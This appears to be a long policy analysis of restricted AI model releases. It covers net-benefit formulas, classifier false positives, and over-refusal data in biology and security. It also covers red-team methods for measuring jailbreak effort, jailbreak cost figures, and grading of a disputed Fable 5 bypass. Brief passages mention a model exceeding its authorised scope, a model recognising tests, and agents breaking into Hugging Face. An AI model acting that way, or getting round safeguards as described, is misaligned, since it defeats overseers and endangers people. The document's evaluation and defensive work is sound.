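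OpenAI withheld a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, instead of releasing it with conditions. In September 2026 it shelved the release planned for October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Better vetting would not have solved that problem, because the problem could affect honest customers too. OpenAI could have released the model without tools or required a person to approve every action. But customers buy such a model largely for long tasks it can complete alone, so these conditions would have removed much of the reason for the release. Monitoring would have preserved more of the benefit, but OpenAI considers it a second layer of protection that cannot replace good alignment.

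By 21 November OpenAI had announced a successor in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model also meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and only Daybreak Red customers can use it with reduced safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes those results less reassuring. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale when OpenAI shelved version 6.1, so the refusal made customers wait some weeks for an improved model, a much smaller loss than refusing the first Astra would have caused.

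## Testing whether the restricted model still serves its purpose

After choosing a set of restrictions, an approver still has to check that the release is worth making with them. The restricted release should go ahead only if it is better than both releasing the model without restrictions and not releasing it at all.

### A formula for net benefit

A release benefits people only to the extent that it improves on what they already have. Suppose the best available model can repair 70 of 100 software flaws and a new one can repair 80, a gain of 10. If the restricted version can repair 72, it keeps 90% of the new model's score but only 20% of the gain.

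The same rule applies to harm, because a release adds little danger if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic used this argument when it found that weaker models could reproduce the results in the Amazon report. Anthropic's proposed jailbreak scale also gives a low "capability gain" score if existing tools can do the same thing.

An approver can combine benefit and harm in one formula:

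net benefit = (k × B) − (t × H) − C

- B is the added value of an unrestricted release, meaning all the good the model would do beyond the best model already available.
- H is the expected harm of an unrestricted release, meaning the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, again counting only what the model adds.
- k is the share of the added value that the restrictions keep.
- t is the share of the expected harm that they let through.
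- C is the cost of running the restrictions, such as vetting users, reviewing logs and waiting for permission. It leaves out the value of blocked requests, because k already accounts for that.

For a full release, k and t are both 1 and C is zero, so the net benefit is B − H. For a refusal, everything is zero.

In an example with invented numbers, an unrestricted release would do 100 units of added good and 120 units of expected harm. The restrictions keep 80% of the good, let through 10% of the harm and cost 5 units to run.

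| Option | Benefit | Harm | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 120 | 0 | −20 |
| Restricted release | 80 | 12 | 5 | 63 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The restricted release is clearly the best option here, but only because it keeps most of the benefit. If it kept just 15%, the net benefit would be 15 − 12 − 5 = −2, and refusing would be slightly better.

Nobody can measure expected harm this precisely, but the formula still shows how large the harm would have to be to change the decision. With the other numbers unchanged, the restricted release is better than a full release if the expected harm is above about 28 units, and better than refusal if it is below 750. An approver who is confident that the harm lies somewhere in that wide range does not need a better estimate to choose the restricted release.

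The value of t should reflect the severity of the harms rather than the number of requests that get through. A classifier that stops 99 of 100 dangerous requests has still failed if the one it misses accounts for nearly all of the expected harm.

### Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one

Most people who ask a model about biology or computer security mean no harm, so even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. In a hypothetical case where users send a million biology requests, 100 of them harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones would block 95 harmful requests and about 20,000 harmless ones.

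- Harmful requests blocked: 95% of 100 = 95
- Harmless requests blocked: 2% of 999,900 = 19,998
- Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one: 19,998 ÷ 95 ≈ 211

Catching more of the harmful requests hardly changes this ratio. A classifier that caught all 100 would still block 200 harmless requests for each harmful one caught. Reducing false positives helps much more, and cutting them by 85% would lower the ratio to about 32.

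A ratio of 211 to 1 may be acceptable if the fallback model answers almost as well, because a blocked user then loses very little, while a single harmful request might contribute to a disaster. The ratio is much harder to accept if each mistaken block ruins a day's work. The approver therefore needs to know what blocked users lose as well as how many there are.

### Independent and all-or-nothing benefits

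In the first example, k was 80%, which assumes that blocking a fifth of the uses removes a fifth of the benefit. This is reasonable if the uses are independent. Someone who translates contracts with a chatbot loses nothing when the chatbot won't discuss viruses. If a model has ten independent uses, each worth 10 units, and nearly all the danger comes from two of them, the developer can block those two and keep 80 units of benefit.

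Other purposes need several abilities together. A security team may need a model to find a flaw, write an exploit to confirm it, fix the flaw and test the fix. Suppose this work is worth 100 units if the model can do all four steps and nothing if it can't. Suppose also that giving security teams the unrestricted model has an expected harm of 60 units. If the developer blocks only exploit writing, the teams can't finish the work, but an attacker who gets into one of their accounts can still search for flaws, so 40% of the expected harm, or 24 units, remains.

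| Option | Independent uses | All-or-nothing purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 − 120 = −20 | 100 − 60 = 40 |
| Restricted release | 80 − 12 − 5 = 63 | 0 − 24 − 5 = −29 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

For the all-or-nothing purpose, the compromise is the worst option because it carries some of the risk and delivers none of the benefit, even though it looks cautious. An approver who considers a harm of 60 tolerable should allow the full release, and one who doesn't should refuse any release.

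Few real purposes are this strict. A security team could confirm some flaws by hand or with an older model. If it succeeded half the time, the restricted release would have a net benefit of 50 − 24 − 5 = 21, which is better than refusal but worse than full release.

A restriction that seems mild when people ask single questions can make a model too unreliable for autonomous work, because each step of a long task gives the classifier another chance to block a step the developer meant to allow. If one mistaken block ends the task, and each of 20 steps has an independent 5% chance of one, only about 36% of tasks will finish (0.95²⁰).

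*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in protein design. A researcher may set up a model to run a series of programs that predict a protein's structure, generate a new design and simulate how it behaves. If the model refuses any step, the whole run stops. The paper cites an earlier test of such work in which three of six frontier models refused every task.

Many harmful attacks also need several steps, and blocking one of them can be enough to stop the attack. Restrictions work best when the harmful use depends on a step that the beneficial uses don't need.

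### Measuring what the restrictions cost

An approver can estimate k for a particular kind of work as follows:

1. Choose complete tasks that match the written aim of the release, such as repairing a flaw from its discovery to the final test.
2. Give the tasks to the best model already available, the restricted model and the unrestricted model, using the same software that real users have.
3. Score the restricted model twice, once counting blocked tasks as failures and once counting the fallback model's answers.
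4. Divide the restricted model's improvement over the available model by the unrestricted model's improvement. The result is the share of the added value that the restrictions keep.
5. Do this separately for each field, and repeat it when the safeguards, the fallback or the best available model changes.

Outsiders can rarely do the second step, because they can't get the unrestricted model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, notes that nobody could independently evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested earlier Anthropic models before their release, but Anthropic reportedly did not give it access to Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Most comparisons between the restricted and unrestricted versions therefore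 come from Anthropic.

At launch, Anthropic's programming tool recorded a switch to the weaker model in a separate log and not in the answer, so evaluators testing the restricted version had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Some evaluators also withheld their private questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days. Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, so any measurement applies only to the version tested.

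### The objection to Fable 5 and the reply

When Fable 5 came out, many researchers complained that its restrictions had removed what made it valuable. Goldman reported that Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, mocked the model as one that would decline to help with AI for cancer. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist objects that the safeguards block questions about health, coursework and research. The writer accuses Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk while showing little public evidence of competence in biology, and fears that this will lead to regulation that slows the search for new treatments.

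Anthropic replied that blocking almost all biology let it offer the model to everyone else. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for research at the company, told Fortune that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 and other frontier models. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, found it considerably better than nearly every other public model he had used. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called it a major advance but thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

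The two sides are mostly talking about different kinds of work, so the evidence has to be separated by field.

### Programming and general work

According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where its classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. The table below shows the results of the step 4 calculation for scores that R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' documents, and for Anthropic's later scores for version 5.1.

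| Test | Best other public model listed | Restricted model | Unrestricted model | Share of added score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) | 80.0 (Fable 5) | 80.3 (Mythos 5) | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6 (Opus 4.8) | 95.0 (Fable 5) | 95.5 (Mythos 5) | 93% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.4 (GPT-5.5) | 84.3 (Fable 5) | 88.0 (Mythos 5) | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 52.3 (Opus 5) | 55.8 (Fable 5.1) | 60.9 (Mythos 5.1) | 41% |

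The restrictions barely lowered scores on the SWE-bench tests, which ask a model to fix problems in real software projects. They lowered scores much more on Terminal-Bench, where the model works through a computer's command line. Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is only about 8% lower than that of Mythos 5.1. But Opus 5 was already close behind Mythos 5.1, so the restrictions removed more than half of the new model's improvement over Opus 5.

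Command-line work probably resembles hacking more often. Fable 5 hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of its Terminal-Bench trials and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, according to Digital Applied (2026), which cites the system card. If the other trials succeeded at Mythos 5's average rate, those that switched succeeded only about 70% of the time, compared with 82.7% for Opus 4.8 on the whole test alone. Either the classifiers interrupted unusually hard tasks, or switching models mid-task makes the result worse.

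The percentages in the table are rough. Anthropic gives no margin of error for Terminal-Bench 4.0, but on a related science test it reports a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model. An error of that size could account for much of the 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. GPT-5.5's baseline score on the earlier test also came from different software. If Opus 4.8 is the baseline instead, Fable 5 kept 30% of the added score.

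The choice of fallback also affects these figures. When Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked a security task, Opus 4.8 finished it, although the newer Opus 5 was available. A different fallback might have raised Fable 5.1's score without any change to the classifiers. The scores also give every task equal weight and do not show whether a company's programmers finished more work.

Independent tests mostly support Anthropic's reply for general work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in the general index run by Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models. The model still ranked first, 3.5% above Opus 4.8. Vals AI, another evaluator, gave Fable 5 an overall score of 75.14% with fallback answers and 74.92% when it counted refusals as failures.

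The results were less favourable on Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks. Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for GPT-5.5. Where Opus 4.8 took over, the pass rate was 17.6%. On this test, Fable 5 was therefore clearly better than Opus 4.8 but no better than GPT-5.5, the best model already available.

These tests only partly support Penn's claim. Fable 5 scored 10.8 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, but only 1.6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

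A model's added value also shrinks as other models improve. By September, Fable 5 scored 42.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Anthropic's tests, ten points below Opus 5, a model that did not exist when Fable 5 launched. An approver who had justified Fable 5 by its skill at the kind of work this benchmark tests would have needed to reconsider the approval after three months.

### Biology

In biology, the objection is largely correct. After the launch, the pseudonymous researcher behind seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 harmless multiple-choice questions. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, but Fable 5's classifier blocked 43:

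| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

In the test, the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, the more dangerous subject. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes, and blocking it reduced k without reducing t. The test was small and covered only one version of the classifier, but the result fits Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 would fall back on most biology and chemistry requests.

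In Vals AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but 56% when refusals counted as failures. Falling back to Opus 4.8 let users keep the help they already had, but could not give them the new model's extra ability in biology.

Anthropic reported that its August update to the biology classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. It later described this figure as the reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The model remained unsuitable for professional research, so the figure does not measure how much of the lost value the update restored.

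An independent test in September confirmed this. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, ran Fable 5.1 more than 10,000 times on its own tests. The model answered only 7 of the 100 tasks in one set on drug development. It refused every long task. It refused nearly everything involving pathogens and some work with less obvious dangers, such as interpreting how a person's genes affect their response to a drug. It never refused tasks about animals commonly used in research, such as mice and zebrafish, and it helped with statistical methods.

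Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started work. It had typically run four commands before the safeguards stopped it, so the researcher lost time as well as the answer. Refusal rates also depended on the software around the model. On one test of biological data analysis, Fable 5.1 refused 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's own programming tool and 49.3% in another tool. An approver who tested only the first would have greatly underestimated how often the model refused in the second.

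LatchBio counted only Fable 5.1's own answers and did not measure how well a fallback would have done. It advised users to turn on a fallback so they wouldn't lose their progress. Fable 5.1 answered too few questions for a fair numerical comparison with Opus 5, but LatchBio found that it avoided several statistical mistakes that Opus 5 made, so the restrictions were withholding a real improvement.

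Mythos models may greatly improve protein design, but Fable 5.1 users can't get this help because their requests for molecular design go to an Opus model. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 helped its protein designers do parts of their work about ten times faster. Nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to particular targets worked in laboratory tests, compared with a usual rate of 10–15%. Two outside organisations ran the tests, but Anthropic selected and published the results.

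Safeguards can also block work that protects people. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on screening biological sequences for danger. Claude Opus 4.8, the first fallback model for Fable 5's blocked biology requests, refused to examine 71 of 100 sequences that stood in for toxins and 18 of 100 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences. A screening service most needs to examine the dangerous sequences, so a general block on toxins could defeat its purpose. Tests of whether a restricted model still serves its purpose should also account for the fallback model's own restrictions.

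Refusing more requests does not necessarily make a model safer. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues gave 19 frontier models the same 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in groups of three, each asking for the same kind of work on a harmless protein, a riskier one, and one from a toxin or a dangerous pathogen. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

The study measured how well the models distinguished between the prompts using Youden's J, which is the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model can't tell them apart. The score equals k − t if every prompt matters equally. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more prompts overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions. It refused more harmless prompts and was no better at detecting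 risky ones.

These results predate Fable 5's release, and AI judges decided which answers counted as refusals. A "risky" prompt wasn't necessarily harmful. One asked for a protein that would bind to a bacterial toxin, which might be useful for an antidote. But the study shows that an approver has to look at refusals of harmless and harmful requests separately, because the overall refusal rate isn't enough to judge a safeguard.

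### Computer security

In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks when the classifiers blocked its answers, and it performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on security work generally. By the definition of k used here, the public kept almost none of the model's added value in security.

Independent test results vary with the type of question. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of Vals AI's security questions, but the model answered all 15 exam questions about computer security in seconds0's test. The classifiers may have allowed textbook knowledge while blocking practical work.

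The looser rules for Fable 5.1, which allow vulnerability searches but not exploits, restored some of this value. That may be enough for programmers who want to find and fix flaws in their own code. Penetration testers also need exploits, so they gain much less from the change, and the benefit to them depends on getting access to Mythos 5.1.

### Restricting, waiting or refusing

The poor results in biology do not show that Anthropic should have withheld Fable 5. Withholding it would not have helped biologists, and it would have denied the model to everyone else. Biologists who used Fable 5 in an app still got answers from Opus 4.8, so most of them only missed a possible improvement. The losses were worse for people whose automated work stopped. seconds0 warned that a single block could halt a whole group of AI agents working together.

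Anthropic could instead have waited until it had a more precise classifier. To compare the two options with another invented example, suppose Fable 5 was worth 12 units a week to the public, of which 2 came from everyday biology questions. If Anthropic had waited eight weeks for a better classifier, the public would have lost 96 units. If it had released the model at once and blocked biology for those eight weeks, the public would have lost 16. Under these assumptions, the early release is much better, even though its classifier is less precise.

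However, this assumes that the developer improves the classifier. A company already earning money from the rest of the model may feel less pressure to do so. Anthropic made a substantial improvement within two months, but mostly for everyday questions.

The critics have a better case for giving biologists fuller access than for refusing the release. Whether everyone should have full access depends on how much harm it could cause. Anthropic believes that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that the model did not cross its threshold for helping create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones on biology tests because they refuse more tasks, but that frontier models keep improving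 on the tasks they do answer. As they improve, full access is likely to become both more useful and more dangerous.

The judgement also depends on the stated aim. If Anthropic released Fable 5 to help with programming and office work, the restrictions left most of its purpose intact. If the aim was to advance medicine, the public release has largely failed so far, however good its results in programming. Any success in biology will have to come from the researchers who get Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program. An approver with that aim should count how many of them complete projects they could not have done with Opus 5.

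## Testing whether the restrictions hold

Restrictions protect people only if they still work when someone tries to get around them. In the formula for net benefit, t is the share of the expected harm that the restrictions fail to prevent. To estimate t, a developer has to let capable people attack the safeguards, then work out what a real attacker would gain from the same effort. It can't estimate t from how its classifiers treat ordinary users.

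In February 2025, the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, published *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which describes a five-step procedure. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute recommends that outsiders either gather the evidence or assess it. It also sees value in publishing the final justification, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

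### Stating the harm and measuring the model

A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks is a rule for users, so nobody can test a safeguard against it. The institute would restate it as a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model. The developer should also specify which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop, because a safeguard that stops an amateur may not stop an intelligence service.

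In July 2026 Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's security classifiers should block. They should always block work such as developing ransomware. They should also block exploit writing, which professionals do legitimately, until Anthropic can better identify those professionals. The classifiers should stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, but Anthropic would prefer to allow searches for easier ones. An approver should ask for such a list before the release, because testers can use it to tell a serious failure from a trivial one. Anthropic published its list only after the government had suspended Fable 5.

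The next step is to test a version of the model without safeguards. If that version can't do the dangerous task, the developer can argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this an inability safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. If the version without safeguards can do the task, the developer has to base the argument on the safeguards instead.

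Testers should compare the result with what attackers could already do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends asking how a model's performance changes a credible route to harm, which a high score on a set of tasks doesn't show. Testers should also date the comparison, because an ability that looks advanced today may become routine defensive practice, as *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, points out.

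### Measuring the effort of a bypass

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could test its safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of a real attack. A red team then tries to get useful answers, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unrestricted model). Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

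The effort needed to get past a safeguard is more informative than the percentage of requests it blocks. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). How well the safeguard works then depends on how long 100 attempts take and whether the developer bans the account first.

The curves are useful only if the red team tries at least as hard as an attacker would. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring people with proven skill, paying them for successes, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer. The team should know as much about the safeguards as attackers will, and have the same access to techniques that circulate online. Except during routine repairs, the developer shouldn't train the safeguards on the team's prompts, because the safeguards might then work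 only against these testers.

Account bans need a separate test, because a team that keeps losing its accounts would spend little time attacking the other safeguards. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which determines how long the penalty is.

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured how much money it takes to jailbreak a model. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or computer security.

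| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all fields; $24 for computer security alone |

These figures assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools with little effort. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some attacks and says a good result doesn't certify a model as secure.

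Test results can become outdated quickly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts that Anthropic's defences withstood 1,700 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak in tests reported in January 2026. In February the UK institute developed a stronger way of searching for jailbreaks, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The two companies' safeguards differed, so the new method may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, an approver in April would have been unwise to rely on tests done before the method was developed.

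### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

A red team might find that a bypass takes six weeks, but the approver still needs to know whether six weeks is enough to protect anyone. Clymer and colleagues answer this with what they call an uplift model, which estimates the harm an AI model adds. They calculate the yearly risk from one kind of attack as:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

- a is the number of attempts each year.
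- D is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it.
- f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The integral therefore gives the average chance of success.

The developer calculates this risk without the model and then with the safeguarded model. The difference is the risk that the release adds. Safeguards reduce that added risk by using up the attacker's time. If an unrestricted user could reach a certain point in four weeks, and getting past the safeguards takes another six, an attacker needs ten weeks to reach it.

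In an invented example, attackers make ten attempts a year, spend ten weeks on each and cause $1 billion in damage if they succeed. With the safeguards in place, ten weeks of work gets them only as far as four weeks would with the unrestricted model.

| | Chance of success | Expected damage per year | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1% | $100 million | None |
| Unrestricted model | 6% | $600 million | $500 million |
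| Safeguarded model | 2% | $200 million | $100 million |

The safeguards let through a fifth of the added harm, so t is 0.2. If the approver's limit were $150 million, this release would pass. If a new technique made evasion faster and raised the chance of success to 3%, the release would add $200 million in harm and fail.

A test can't supply that limit, so somebody has to choose it. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that setting thresholds on measured effectiveness would make release decisions more transparent. But company safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. A developer without a numerical limit could run every test and still have no agreed point at which the model fails.

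Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Cautious inputs make the calculation less likely to understate the risk, but too much caution would produce false alarms that burden developers. The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so a release that might attract a foreign state would need a separate case.

The 2025 paper sets aside rare cases of a model acting against its developer's wishes, partly because the AI assistant it describes can't cause large-scale harm on its own. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, an approver can no longer assume this of the most capable models. The approver needs evidence about how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it, which tests of misuse safeguards don't provide.

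### Detecting and closing a bypass

Clymer and colleagues would keep the red team working after release, because many more people will then be looking for weaknesses. Their hypothetical developer promises to fix the problem within a month of learning that the risk is on course to exceed the limit. To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In the simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because a novice's project takes a long time even with the model's help.

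The figure of a month is arbitrary, and the paper leaves faster threats, which may include computer attacks, as an open problem. After the June directive, Anthropic took up to 18 days to produce a classifier that blocked the reported technique. That might be fast enough to disrupt a months-long biological project but too slow to stop a break-in, so a developer also needs a cruder measure it can apply within hours, such as blocking a whole category of requests while it works on the fix.

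A developer can't repair a bypass that nobody reports. Most AI laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 is more open, because anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement and publish it after agreeing the timing with the company. But it covers only computer security and pays nothing, whereas the developer in the example safety case offers rewards and buys jailbreaks on black markets.

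Clymer and colleagues suggest practising the response to a bypass before release. An approver could go further and ask testers to use a new bypass without warning, then record how long the developer takes to notice it, stop it and fix the weakness.

### Grading a bypass

Since no safeguard is likely to be perfect, the approver needs to decide beforehand how serious a bypass has to be to end an approval. Anthropic proposed four criteria when it brought Fable 5 back, and explained them further in a draft scale that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical):

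- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of use in an attack:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Ease of discovery:** how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

The table scores two invented cases on a scale from 0 to 3. In the first, anyone can copy a prompt from a public forum and use it for dozens of hacking tasks, but the prompt gets only help that weaker models already give. In the second, a specialist spends weeks working out a secret technique that needs expert guidance at every step. The technique gets the model to find one type of serious flaw that no other model can find.

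| Criterion | Public prompt | Secret technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Breadth | 3 | 1 |
| Ease of use in an attack | 3 | 0 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 |
| Simple total | 9 | 4 |

Under Anthropic's draft, scoring stops if the capability gain is zero, so the public prompt is only informational and the secret technique is the more serious finding. Simple addition would make the public prompt look worse. Reviewers can't lower a score, but they can raise it if they think the calculation understates the danger, for example because the technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

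The Frontier Model Forum released a similar system in November 2026, with four scores from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the system also treats capability gain as the most important score. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then.

Both systems measure the gain from a jailbreak against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

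Rating a bypass as less serious when attackers can get the same help elsewhere makes sense for a single case, since blocking that help achieves little. But it could weaken standards across the industry. If one developer releases a capable model with poor safeguards, bypasses of every comparable model would be rated less serious. FAR.AI's results show how uneven safeguards already are. An approver could record which tools were available on the day of the approval and score each bypass against both that list and the current one. A growing gap between the two scores would show that the whole market had become more dangerous.

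### The dispute over the June finding

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score zero for capability gain, because weaker models found the same flaws and reproduced the one exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass. A score of zero would end the scoring, however easy the technique was to use or discover.

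Katie Moussouris, apparently the only outside expert to have read the Amazon report at the time, broadly agreed. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes her account that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, and that the work took several manual steps. She concluded that it should never have triggered an export control. More than 100 security experts and technology executives, including Moussouris, also signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. They argued that other models could do the same work and that defenders were losing their best tools. The letter is good evidence of how security professionals saw the decision, but most of the signatories probably hadn't read the report.

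The case for Anthropic's standard is that a suspension should prevent some harm, and this one prevented little if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. A stricter standard would also reward developers whose safeguards nobody had examined closely.

The government treated the jailbreak itself as grounds for action. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, said Anthropic had refused to fix it and that the controls were meant to make the company do so, according to *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026). Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, according to a Semafor story cited in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. It is unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic disputed the suspicion and said officials had never raised it with the company.

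The government's standard makes the most sense as a response to uncertainty. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell without safeguards. Two days after its launch, a credible company reported a way to bypass them. The first flaws someone finds with a new technique may be easy ones, and waiting for proof that it also works on hard ones could mean waiting for an attack. On this view, the developer should have to show that the bypass is harmless before the model stays on sale. Even thezvi, who denies that there was a jailbreak, thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked.

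Anthropic's own list of what it says it blocks gives the government some further support. The list includes the automatic generation of exploits, but by the company's account the model had produced code showing how to exploit one flaw. Weaker models could do the same, so the code may have posed no practical danger, but the safeguard still let through a kind of output it was supposed to stop.

The two standards can be combined. A model should lose its approval if a bypass gives attackers significant help they can't get elsewhere and the developer can't fix it before attackers can use it. If nobody yet knows how much help the bypass gives, a brief restriction is reasonable while someone finds out. CNAS recommends that government testers reproduce a reported jailbreak and its variants, then try it on models from across the industry. On the public evidence, this approach could have justified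 a short pause in June, but not a long suspension unless the tests found something worse than Amazon had found.

Anthropic published its criteria while its own product was in dispute, and the rule about capability gain produces the result the company had argued for. Techzine is wary of this in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, although it agrees that the bypass was minor. The Forum's version doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum. But four days before Anthropic announced its criteria, CNAS also proposed giving a low rating to abilities that are already available, so the rule isn't just a convenient defence. The larger risk is that developers will score their own failures, so an approver could adopt the criteria and have someone other than the developer apply them.

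### What the testers established

Anthropic says CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, praised both the old and the new safeguards. If that is accurate, the department's own experts didn't think the original safeguards had generally failed. But in its announcement, Anthropic gives no figures or methods for CAISI's tests and doesn't say whether CAISI tried the Amazon technique on harder flaws.

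The UK institute's results were more mixed. Citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, CNAS reports that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. The jailbreak presumably worked for only some kinds of requests, since Anthropic says no tester found a universal one. Even so, a few days of expert work is a modest barrier for a well-funded attacker.

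FAR.AI's July test supports the claim that Fable 5 was unusually well protected, but it can't settle the June dispute. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, so a narrow bypass like Amazon's wouldn't have counted, and it probably tested the model after the repair. Its $14,000 figure is also less than half of what the novice in the example safety case could spend.

None of the published tests settles whether the technique could have drawn out abilities that weaker models lacked. Testers could have checked by using it on Fable 5 to look for flaws that Mythos 5 could find and Opus 4.8 couldn't. If Fable 5 had found those flaws, the government would have been right about the danger, and if it had failed on a large and varied set of them, Anthropic's claim would have been much stronger.

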